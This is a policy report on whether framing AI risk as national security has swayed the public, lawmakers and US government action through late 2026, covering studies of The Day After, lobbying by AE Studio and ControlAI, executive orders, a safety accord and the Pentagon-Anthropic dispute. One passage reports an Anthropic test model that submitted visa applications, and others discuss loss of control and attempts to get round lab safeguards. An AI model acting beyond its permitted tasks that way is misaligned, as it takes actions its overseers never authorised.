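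*Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986), a review of surveys and experiments, reports that more than a dozen studies found the film *The Day After* had no effect on nuclear policy preferences. One reason is that 77% of Americans already supported a mutual nuclear freeze. After the broadcast, both viewers and people who had not watched thought more about nuclear war, so the publicity probably mattered at least as much as the film. This effect faded after several weeks.

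Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, object that polls on government policy missed much of the film's effect. They surveyed households two weeks before the film and again afterwards. People felt less able to help prevent a war but were more likely to say they intended to take part in antinuclear activities, especially if they had watched the film. Fiske's review suggests that these intentions had limited results, as people contacted antinuclear groups mainly for information.

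None of these researchers could randomly assign people to watch the film, so other events that autumn may explain some of the changes. Powell notes in a University of Chicago master's thesis that Americans' sense that nuclear war was imminent had peaked in 1982 and was already falling by the time of the broadcast.

A television drama built on the opposite fear also had little effect. The 1987 series *Amerika* showed the United States under Soviet occupation, which makes it the closest precedent for a drama about losing an AI race to China. EPPC (1987), a conservative think tank, gives figures from Adams for opinion before and after the series. The share of people who thought the United States spent too little on its military was 15% both times, and the share who thought it spent too much fell only from 45% to 42%. These figures come second-hand from a newspaper column, but they offer no evidence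 that a story about Chinese superintelligence would build support for a crash programme.

### How the White House used the film

Reagan watched *The Day After* at Camp David about a month before the public did, and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". In an article for a military history site, also titled *The Day After*, Craig (2023) argues that the film and other events of that autumn, including a NATO exercise that the Soviet military nearly mistook for a nuclear attack, led to a "stark reversal" in his rhetoric and policy. Overpeck finds no immediate change. Reagan continued to deploy new missiles in Europe and sped up research on missile defence, which he thought was the best way to prevent a nuclear war. Even if the film affected him deeply, it seems at first to have strengthened his commitment to policies he already favoured.

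*The Day After* (Hopkins, 1983), a White House memo dated 3 November, recommended using the film of the same name to promote "our country's national security interests". Kevin Hopkins, who ran the White House Office of Policy Information, told conservatives not to attack the film's quality or politics. He wanted them to agree that nobody could win a nuclear war, then argue that a strong deterrent and negotiated arms cuts were the way to prevent one.

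Hopkins also rewrote the plot so that Reagan announces a unilateral freeze, which emboldens the Soviet Union to close off West Berlin and overrun West Germany. NATO uses a nuclear weapon to stop the advance, and the same war follows. Supporters of a race could do this to almost any story about AI by accepting every frightening scene and adding that the disaster happened because America paused and China didn't.

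### Mock campaigns for an AI Manhattan Project

No published experiment appears to have tested a mock advertisement, poster or speech calling for an AI Manhattan Project, whether to win a race or to make AI safe. One mock-up with a different message is a website for an invented fund that offers film-makers $300 to $5,000 to make shorts about AI risk, each under five minutes long. Its featured film is about AI in nuclear systems speeding up a crisis. The fund's premise is that people don't care about AI safety because they can't imagine what could go wrong. This premise is testable, but the site is only a design concept and doesn't test it.

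A mock speech would be harder to test than a written message, because viewers might respond to the actor or the music instead of the Manhattan Project comparison. The same actor would have to record the speech with and without the comparison.

### Vivid stories and probability

Vivid stories can make people consider a danger they would rather ignore. Brandon Stoddard, the ABC executive who thought of *The Day After*, believed fear had paralysed Americans. According to The Bulwark's *The Day My Father Scared America*, he wanted the film to make them talk about nuclear war and decide what to do about it. Fiske offers some support for this approach. Most Americans pictured nuclear war abstractly, for example as total destruction, while antinuclear activists had more concrete and detailed images. But activists also believed political action could work, and their images may have come from thinking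 about the subject so much. A film that supplied only the images might leave people frightened and inactive.

Stories may influence opinions about AI more than *The Day After* influenced opinions about nuclear weapons. Americans had known about nuclear weapons for almost 40 years when the film aired in 1983, and most had settled views. Fiske found that young and politically inexperienced people learned the most from the film, and a much larger share of the public is inexperienced with the issue of AI.

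The main objection to fictional scenarios is that adding detail makes a story seem more likely even though it makes the story less likely. Suppose a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if the previous ones did. The chance that all ten happen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Readers who find every step believable may conclude that the whole story is probable. Fiske cites research from 1978 suggesting that imagining an event can make it seem more likely. It isn't clear how far the film *The Day After* had this effect. Adams found no change in how likely people thought a nuclear war was, while Schofield and Pavelchak found that the film and its publicity affected those estimates.

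Critics have raised a similar objection to "AI 2027". Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, calls it a work of fiction rather than science. He reports that one of its creators moved the dates back, and that this angered the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan. Officials who had taken 2027 as a firm prediction had some reason to feel misled, and they may be slower to believe later warnings, even though a later date doesn't refute the scenario's account of what could go wrong.

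Publishing several scenarios can reduce the problem. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* offers policymakers ten endings, including some in which AI hits technical limits, and lists the assumptions behind each scenario. This gives a fairer picture of the uncertainty, though ten endings are harder to remember than one and may get less attention.

### Labelling invented material

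Campaigners have good reasons to label invented material as fictional. People can't judge an argument well if they think a fictional event happened, and the stakes are higher when the event concerns national security. A fake intelligence memo about a Chinese breakthrough could push American officials towards the kind of strike that eight people in the Telegram pilot imagined authorizing, and it could also alarm officials in Beijing. If someone exposed the memo as fake, campaigners would lose credibility, and their opponents could use it to discredit real warnings.

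A label that only says "fiction" may not be enough. "AI 2027" is both a story and a forecast, so readers need to know how likely its authors think it is and which parts they are least sure of. Future of Life Institute's *Artificial Escalation backstory* goes further than most fiction by putting its notes and references in grey boxes beside the invented events, so readers can see where the evidence stops. The mock film fund's website includes an application form and sensibly carries a banner across the top stating that the fund is not a real organization. Both labels would be lost in a short clip or a cropped screenshot, so campaigners who invent a speech or a poster should put the label inside the image itself.

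Labeling a story as fiction could make it less persuasive, but nobody seems to have tested this for AI. *The Day After* was plainly a drama, and it still frightened people. Researchers have a better reason than campaigns to leave a label off at first, because participants who know an article is invented may not react as they normally would. Researchers can also tell all the participants the truth at the end of the session, whereas a campaign has no reliable way to reach the people who saw its advertisement.

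## Evidence from lawmakers and their offices

Advocates report that national security arguments get some lawmakers to listen, but nobody has shown that these arguments win votes for AI safety measures. In a large field experiment on American state legislators, emails about technological competition attracted no more interest than emails about ethics. Advocates' accounts are more detailed, but advocates have a stake in the result and mostly describe lawmakers who agreed to meet.

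### What lawmakers respond to

Lawmakers have little time to learn about AI. García Martínez writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that members of the UK Parliament often have only two to five staff and must handle everything from local bus services to bills on subjects they have never studied. Congressional offices rarely use polls to learn constituents' policy views. They rely on politically active constituents and interest groups, and tend to discount mass campaigns that advocacy groups organize online. A poll showing that 80% of adults favour safety rules may therefore have little influence on these offices.

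Lawmakers take cues from their best-informed colleagues and respond when those colleagues change position, according to the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, an interview with the political scientist Adam Zelizer. Committees also have interests to protect. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) recounts that after Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, some incoming committee leaders lobbied against a special panel on AI because it would take work away from them. Calling AI a national security issue could give the defence and intelligence committees a stronger claim to it, and their members may be more used to arguments about China than about consumer protection.

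Lawmakers divide by party more over what to do about AI than over whether to worry about it. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022. About three quarters of Democrats and 70% of Republicans called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern, but 67% of Democrats wanted formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. Republicans also thought listening to private companies was much more important than Democrats did. Only about 2% of the legislators invited took part. With roughly 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, the survey could reliably detect only differences of about 26 percentage points or more, so the parties may agree less about the risks than the results suggest.

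Jacobson and colleagues also studied how states passed early AI laws. In 2019 Idaho considered a bill on algorithms that assess defendants before trial. Supporters first argued that the algorithms could be racially biased, which opponents denied or called speculative. The Republican sponsor then argued for transparency instead. This won enough votes for the bill to pass unanimously, but without its requirement that the tools be shown to be free of bias. Advocates who present AI safety as national security could similarly win a law that protects American models from Chinese spies but lose the rules meant to keep those models under control.

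Jacobson and colleagues use the term "subsystem shopping" for advocates' efforts to move a new issue into a policy area where it will meet less resistance. In Colorado, a 2021 bill on insurance algorithms passed on a party-line vote after insurers and civil rights groups testified against each other. A year later, a bill to limit facial recognition won votes from both parties, including from some vocal opponents of the insurance bill. Six academics supported the second bill at its hearings, and none had testified on the first. With so few cases, it is hard to tell whether the witnesses, the subject or the argument made the difference.

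### Emails to 7,300 legislative offices

The best experimental evidence on how lawmakers respond to messages about AI comes from Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*. In late 2021 they worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices, and assigned each office one of six messages at random. The messages varied in two ways:

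- Strategy: The email told a story, gave expert information or, in the control version, only described the think tank.
- Issue frame: The email emphasized either technological competition or the ethical implications of AI.

Schiff and Schiff (2024) explain in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* that one story was about growing competition between the United States and China. Another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software. The emails also invited legislators to a webinar in December 2021. Schiff and Schiff measured engagement by recording whether anyone clicked on a link to further material, registered for the webinar or attended it.

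Compared with the control email, expert information increased engagement by 28% and stories by 34%. Schiff and Schiff conclude that stories work as well as expertise. The competition and ethics frames also did equally well, regardless of party. Offices in better-resourced legislatures engaged more, as did those in states with less experience of AI policy. Stories may also help on other subjects. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention* describes five randomized trials of emails to legislators about substance use.

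The increases of 28% and 34% are relative to the control group, so a 34% rise could mean that engagement went from 3% of offices to 4%, or from 30% to 40%. The finding that the two frames did equally well is approximate. If 5% of offices engaged, an experiment of this size could reliably detect only gaps of about 1.4 percentage points or more between the frames, which is over a quarter of the engagement rate.

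Schiff and Schiff measured attention, which campaigners need, but they did not measure policy support. A legislator who wants to defeat AI regulation has good reason to open a fact sheet or attend a webinar about it, and a junior staffer may be the one who clicks. Someone who attends a webinar because of a story about China could leave wanting subsidies, export controls or safety tests. Members of Congress might also respond more strongly to a story about China than state legislators, who have little responsibility for foreign policy.

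### AE Studio's meetings with Republicans

AE Studio, a company that works on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), spent the months before the 2024 election pitching the issue to Republicans. Its account, *Making a conservative case for alignment*, describes meetings with representatives of the House AI task force, senior congressional staff and think-tank researchers. Many became alarmed when they learned technical basics, such as how little developers understand the inner workings of their own models. Examples of poor security at leading labs and Chinese theft of intellectual property then made the problem seem urgent. Appeals to national security and technological supremacy "consistently resonated".

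Some of the people AE Studio briefed suggested measures themselves, including more money for the government's AI safety institute and Pentagon preparation for AGI. When lawmakers asked how to solve the problem, AE Studio recommended a public-private research effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project. It reports that they were receptive. This is unusually direct evidence of how lawmakers react to such a proposal.

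The request was easy for Republicans to like because AE Studio told them that alignment did not require slowing AI down and might even make American systems more capable. AE Studio recommends light regulation, so its account provides no evidence on whether the same language would win support for mandatory tests or a halt. AE Studio would also be a natural candidate for the research money. It acknowledges that it was at first reluctant to promote the kind of research it does, and did so after people advised it to be more direct. It does not say how many people it met or how many were unmoved, and it names no bill that resulted.

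### ControlAI's meetings with British lawmakers

ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants to prohibit superintelligence, told British lawmakers from the start that AI could cause human extinction. García Martínez, who leads this work, held more than 150 meetings between September 2024 and February 2026. Of these, 140 were first briefings, and lawmakers themselves attended 126 of them. About 42% of the first briefings were with members of the House of Commons, 35% with members of the House of Lords and 22% with members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

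ControlAI asked each lawmaker to sign a short statement. Staff and MPs who saw an early version warned that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". By early 2026, 112 lawmakers had signed. The signatures are good evidence that the warning was wrong and that advocates who avoid mentioning extinction may be more cautious than necessary.

The signatures on ControlAI's statement are much weaker evidence that extinction is a better argument than national security, because the statement uses both. It cites experts who say that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority, adds that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security", and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. ControlAI's website presents the signatures as support for a campaign to prevent extinction, while its *2025 Impact report* presents the signatories as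 people who recognize superintelligence as a national security threat.

Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat*, interviewed Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords who leads the campaign there with ControlAI. She wanted the government to recognize superintelligence as a security threat, but also to invest heavily in British AI.

In *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, lgonza reports 125 signatories by May 2026. The 93 in Westminster were split almost equally between the two houses, so fewer than 50 of the 650 MPs had signed. Of the lawmakers who had not signed before meeting ControlAI, roughly half signed afterwards. About three staff did most of this work, and they recruited supporters faster than most of the eight British campaigns in the comparison. The Climate and Nature Bill campaign, for example, gained about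 45 parliamentarians a year. But lgonza and a co-author belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI, and they chose the comparisons themselves.

Signing a statement may not take much conviction. One critic counted 35 MPs among the first 112 signatories and pointed out that nearly as many, 33, had signed a motion in February 2026 about the dangers of chatbots. The critic also searched for what five of the 35 had said about AI, and found that only one had spoken about superintelligence. For the others, the search found only comments about deepfakes or data centres, or nothing at all.

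Later requests were more specific. In March 2026, 11 MPs co-sponsored an amendment that would let ministers shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. In September, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to ban superintelligence. The bill's definition of superintelligence, quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, covers systems that could cause "serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" by undermining human authorities. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill.

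The letter shows that dozens of lawmakers will publicly back a ban as a response to a "national and international security threat". The government said it did not support the bill, and bills introduced by ordinary MPs rarely become law without government help.

### Why the meetings cannot show what worked

AE Studio and ControlAI give different advice. AE Studio thinks conservatives should make the case to other conservatives in terms of American leadership. García Martínez of ControlAI found that a lawmaker's background in computing or interest in problems such as climate change mattered more than party, and warns advocates not to change their message to please a party. Each group may be right about its own audience, but neither can show that its message caused the result.

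Neither AE Studio nor ControlAI had a comparison group. AE Studio did not brief similar Republicans without mentioning security, and ControlAI did not leave extinction out of half its briefings. AE Studio's listeners also met sympathetic conservatives who explained how AI works, so the messenger or the technical lesson may have mattered more than the appeal to national security.

The lawmakers who agreed to meet were probably more interested in AI, or more worried about it, than those who declined. García Martínez also mentions other changes during the campaigns, such as sexualized deepfakes and the visible pace of AI progress. She says that after 40 or 50 lawmakers had signed, the signers began introducing colleagues and recruitment became easier. Some later signers may therefore have been persuaded more by trust in a colleague than by ControlAI's argument.

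Both groups also reported on their own work and had reason to emphasize success. The signatures are public, so anyone can count them, but only the people in the room know how receptive AE Studio's listeners were.

Zelizer's own research used a better method. He prepared briefings on 16 real bills in a southern state legislature, then met about 75 legislators and briefed each on four bills chosen at random, so he could compare legislators who had been briefed on a bill with those who had not. A campaign could similarly open half its meetings with national security and half with extinction, then ask every lawmaker to support the same bill. If half of lawmakers normally agreed, a campaign with 140 meetings could reliably detect only a difference of about 24 percentage points or more between the two openings. The difference would be harder to detect if lawmakers discussed the meetings with each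 other.

### "AI safety" or "AI security"

After the British and American governments removed "safety" from the names of their AI institutes in 2025, people who work on AI policy debated whether to rename the whole field "AI security". The political case for doing so is that some Republicans associate "AI safety" with censorship and left-wing politics. AE Studio warned that the right could come to dismiss all safety concerns as "woke AI".

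Supporters of the change also argue that "security" is an accurate term. In their view, "safety" refers to the harm a country's AI might do to others, which is a moral question, while "security" refers to the harm AI might do to the country itself, which governments are more likely to cooperate to prevent. They add that a system that escapes human control would threaten a state much as a foreign enemy does. Hunt, a member of the House of Lords, makes a similar argument in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*. He warns that governments seeking a military advantage could endanger their own security by losing control of military AI, and calls for an international agreement.

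Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, objects that lawmakers would see through a change of name from "AI safety" to "AI security". He imagines a "head of AI security" who goes to Congress to argue for limits on open-source models and warn about loss of control. People would soon notice the resemblance to the "head of AI safety" they already knew and ask what the difference was. Leicht argues that the advocate would need a better answer than the word's appeal to Republicans.

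The objection is strongest against advocates who want to rename their policies without changing them. It is weaker when the work plainly concerns security, such as protecting model weights from theft or testing whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. Congress may see the same distinction. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, expects that measures against model theft and chip smuggling could win large majorities in both parties, but he thinks strong AI regulation would struggle to get the 67 Senate votes needed to override a presidential veto. If he is right, the security label would help most with policies that are already popular.

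Adopting the language of security can also commit advocates to its assumptions. In the 1950s, American scientists who wanted to ban nuclear tests for moral reasons found that they had to support nuclear deterrence to have any influence. Equally qualified scientists then disputed whether a ban was feasible or useful, which damaged the campaigners' reputation as objective experts. Similarly, an AI researcher who tells Congress that safety will help America stay ahead may later find it hard to argue that America should stop.

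ControlAI is trying to use the language of security without making that concession. Miotti writes in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that the organization has shared a draft ban with congressional offices in both parties. The ban would not restrict other AI development for defence and competitiveness, and he wants the United States to combine it with efforts to prevent superintelligence in every other country, including China. This gives lawmakers who worry about China a reason to support a ban, if they believe other countries can be made to comply.

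### Conservatives who reject the race

Some conservatives dislike the argument about China that AE Studio found useful. At the 2025 National Conservatism conference, a gathering of the nationalist right, Michael Toscano of the Family First Technology Initiative attacked the claim that America must develop AI quickly to beat China and grow the economy. He said Americans were being asked to "part ways with everything", including a happier future for their children and grandchildren. Geoffrey Miller, a psychologist, told an executive at Palantir, a defence software company, that the AI industry shared almost none of the movement's beliefs.

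Other speakers were also deeply suspicious of the technology companies, though some thought AI could be useful if society controlled it. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, questioned whether people in Silicon Valley were loyal to the United States. He was appealing to patriotism to criticize the same American companies that supporters of an AI race want the government to help.

The speakers were not a representative sample of Republicans, and Miller was already active in the AI safety community. Their complaints included extinction, unemployment and the liberal politics of AI developers. One sceptic of an alliance between the two groups argued that a company could satisfy many of these critics by giving its chatbot more conservative opinions, without making AI safer. Hostility to the industry therefore doesn't guarantee support for safety tests or a treaty. But a Republican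 office that shares Toscano's view could see a briefing about beating China as lobbying for the companies it distrusts.

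## What governments have done with the security argument

American officials have used national security mainly as a reason to develop AI faster. In 2026 they also began citing it when asking companies for tests and audits, but by early December the federal government had made none of these compulsory. Advocates probably supplied some of the officials' vocabulary. It is much harder to show that they changed a decision, because hacking by AI agents, company lobbying and rivalry with China would have pushed officials in the same directions anyway.

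### An official call for a Manhattan Project

One of the main recommendations in the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's November 2024 report to Congress was a crash programme to be the first to reach AGI. The Commission wanted the government to sign multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the Pentagon to give AI supplies its highest priority rating, which lets an order jump ahead of other customers' orders. Both measures were meant to speed up development, and neither concerned safety research. Congress does not have to follow the Commission's advice and has not created the programme.

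Energy Secretary Wright spoke of "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025 while visiting Oak Ridge, where Groves had built his uranium plants, but he issued no order. The comparison was a natural one for him because the Energy Department inherited the original project's laboratories. It also helped the department's case for a leading role in AI.

### Taking "safety" out of the institutes' names

On 14 February 2025, three days after Vice President Vance's speech in Paris, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said it would focus on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute continued to test advanced models, but with a narrower definition of safety.

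The US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that censorship and regulation had for too long operated "under the guise of national security", whereas Britain's government was using security as a reason to keep testing AI. Lutnick still wanted the center to check that commercial systems met national security standards, so the American change favored speed but did not end the testing.

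### The Action Plan and the Genesis Mission

In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes the plan as a call to remove "onerous regulations" that hold back American leadership. According to a later White House statement, carried by the Azerbaijani news site 1news.az, the plan contains more than 90 federal measures for winning the race through faster innovation, new infrastructure and international leadership. The plan also included safety measures, asking agencies to test advanced models for cyber and weapons risks and to support research on understanding and controlling AI systems.

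President Trump's order of 24 November 2025, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), is the most formal use of the Manhattan Project comparison so far. It opens by saying that America is "in a race for global technology dominance" in AI, then calls for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025), the order tells the Energy Department to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data into a single system, where AI can help run experiments and learn from the results.

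The order aims to speed up scientific research. It does not set out to build AGI before China, make AI controllable or hold anything back, the three things advocates usually request when they make the comparison. The order invokes the Manhattan Project, but by September 2026 the government had announced more than $5 billion for the mission, roughly a sixth of what the Manhattan Project cost in today's dollars.

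In December 2025 Trump cited national security in opposing state regulation of AI. His order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), begins by claiming that American leadership in AI will promote "national and economic security and dominance", then directs the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. This is very close to the reasoning Abiri criticizes in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*.

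### Voluntary review of new models

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, comes closer to what safety advocates want. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a scheme that works as follows:

1. The government develops classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and other advanced cyber tasks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
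2. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on will count.
3. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

Every step is voluntary for the developer. The order says that nothing in this part authorizes compulsory licensing, preclearance or permits for new AI models. Other parts tell agencies to improve their own cyber defences, set up a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws, and prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to hack.

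The order serves both speed and safety. It praises the administration for refusing to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation" and promises to deploy the best and most secure technology rapidly. Its safety measures are real but narrow, because the tests that decide which models the order covers measure only cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon, or that its developer could not control, would fall outside the scheme unless it also had strong cyber capabilities.

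The deadline for designing the scheme was 1 August. Three days later the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies to clear up confusion about the rules for frontier models. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, Nolan (2026) reports that the government did not publish the result and that smaller labs were unhappy. As securitization theory predicts, officials kept the tests and the rules from the public, but they expressly gave up the power to stop a release.

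### "Super Intelligence" and the White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The order places no duties on companies. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that the new term has the same legal meaning as the old one, at least for now. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* defines the term as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people have set.

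An email spam filter is super intelligence by that definition. The order therefore did not directly promote speed or safety, but it has made the argument about superintelligence harder to follow. Anyone who asks Congress to ban superintelligence must now explain that they don't use the word as the executive branch does, and pollsters will have the same trouble. The order gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, until late November to propose a new legal definition, which only Congress can adopt.

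Six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump the same day. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists them as the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Companies that train and deploy frontier models are supposed to have four layers of protection:

- Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment in training and in use. These cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from breaking into other systems.
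- An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether anyone has fixed the problems they reveal.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
- An independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from all of them.

The accord covers more dangers than the June order and directly addresses loss of control. Its enforcement is weak because it creates no legal requirements and the companies hire their own auditors. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Palantir's leaders attended the White House meeting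 but did not sign.

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials and the signatories set deadlines on 3 December. The companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a process for the controls by the end of 2026. They committed to minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have a board committee review their compliance by the same date. Deadlines make it easier to embarrass a company that does nothing, but it was too early to know whether the signatories would meet them.

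Trump's government was much less willing to consider international limits. Kratsios told the United Nations Security Council on 23 September that countries should avoid creating new international bodies that could constrain innovation. Advocates had spent three years arguing that national survival depended on a treaty, but the United States still opposed one six days before the accord.

### The Super Intelligence Force

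On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its job is "to ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" and to protect Americans' interests (quoted in Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Clayton's three deputies are Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office.

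The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, and its report is due 120 days later, around 12 February 2027. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force also asked the president's council of science advisers to evaluate risks in cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability", which includes loss of control.

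According to media accounts in Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the charter's questions include whether the law should require labs to report breaches, hacks and attempts to get round their safeguards to the government, and what harm excessive regulation could do. For now, Michael will build a reporting system for labs. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes the task force's first case, an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". They did not discuss any new laws or rules at their first meeting.

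The methods under discussion come largely from finance, even though putting an intelligence chief in charge of AI policy looks like securitization. Clayton has pointed to how the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Reserve manage risk, and the accord's auditors and board committees would be familiar to any bank. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* describes an interview in which Kupor talked about product liability and outside audits. He wanted the government to be able to check companies' safety claims for itself. He also used the race frame to reject a slowdown, arguing that America's adversaries would carry on regardless.

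The Justice Department set up its own task force in a memorandum of 13 October. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) says the task force will coordinate cases against foreign states, criminal organizations and companies that misuse AI, and advise on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". The task force also takes over the work of an earlier AI task force from January 2026. It focuses much more on stopping people from misusing or compromising American AI than on whether American developers can control what they build.

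Democrats doubted that the president's task force would achieve much. Senator Mark Warner welcomed Clayton's appointment but said the administration had resisted safeguards without offering a serious alternative for addressing the security risks, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force*. Trump had promised less oversight in the name of American leadership, and Warner was asking for more on national security grounds. Both could support the appointment because it did not require them to settle that disagreement yet.

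### Selling chips to the rival

The US government has agreed to let companies sell China the equipment to compete, which suggests that the race frame did not decide policy. In December 2025, the month of the order on state laws, it agreed to let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that the decision followed months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. The Pentagon now lists both as Chinese military companies.

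None of the approved chips had shipped as of May, and Nvidia has since halted H200 shipments to China. Supporters of the sales also argue on security grounds that Chinese developers who depend on American hardware are less likely to build a rival industry. Still, Aschenbrenner, Harris and Harris, and many members of Congress would have predicted a different decision from a government that talked so much about dominance. The security argument seems weaker when a large American company stands to lose money from it.

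Congress began to oppose chip sales to China more strongly in November 2026, after a scandal about Huang and suspected Chinese intelligence. Leaders of both parties supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill, and one proposal would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. On 16 November, the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips through data centres abroad. These measures would slow China without slowing American labs.

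### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon used its security powers against an AI company that wanted limits on the use of its models. According to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, 2026), the dispute began when Anthropic sought assurances from the government that the military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

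The government argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a danger to national security. The concern has some merit, because a commander who relies on a model needs to know that its maker will not change or restrict it during an operation. But the government could have addressed this by buying from another company. A formal designation also shows other companies what may happen if they ask for similar limits.

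Courts have disagreed about the government's conduct. In August 2026 a federal court in California, ruling on a parallel designation under a different law, found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, accepting the argument about Anthropic's influence over its models. Because the two decisions concern different laws, neither simply cancels the other. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026).

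The appeals ruling is awkward for advocates who want governments to treat AI safety as national security, because a developer that finds a dangerous flaw has to be able to change, restrict or switch off its model. The accord assumes that companies will use this kind of control, and Anthropic's chief executive signed it four days after the court accepted that Anthropic's control was a security risk. Officials may want developers to be able to restrain a model when it threatens the public, but not when the military wants to use it. If so, the security argument gives officials the final say on which uses are acceptable, and safety advocates may disagree with their decisions.

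### How much advocacy explains

Official action has often followed advocacy, but that alone is weak evidence that advocacy caused it. The Commission called for a Manhattan Project for AI five months after Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, and he may have influenced it. But Congress created the Commission in 2000 to watch the security effects of trade with China, so its members would have worried about Chinese AI anyway. One of them, Jacob Helberg, also advised the head of Palantir, which sells software to the Pentagon.

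The record of lobbying is clearer for the Action Plan. OpenAI warned about the Chinese Communist Party in a March 2025 submission to the officials drafting the plan. Four months later, they published a plan about winning the AI race. The submission shows that companies made the race argument to these officials while they were writing the plan. But the officials may not have needed persuading, since Trump had already ordered them in January to pursue AI dominance.

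OpenAI's influence on the June 2026 order is even harder to judge. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues on security grounds for federal oversight, saying that only the government has classified intelligence, secure computing and expertise in defending against nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, dates the blueprint to 2 June and notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders that week. Khan dates the order to 1 June, but its official text is dated 2 June.

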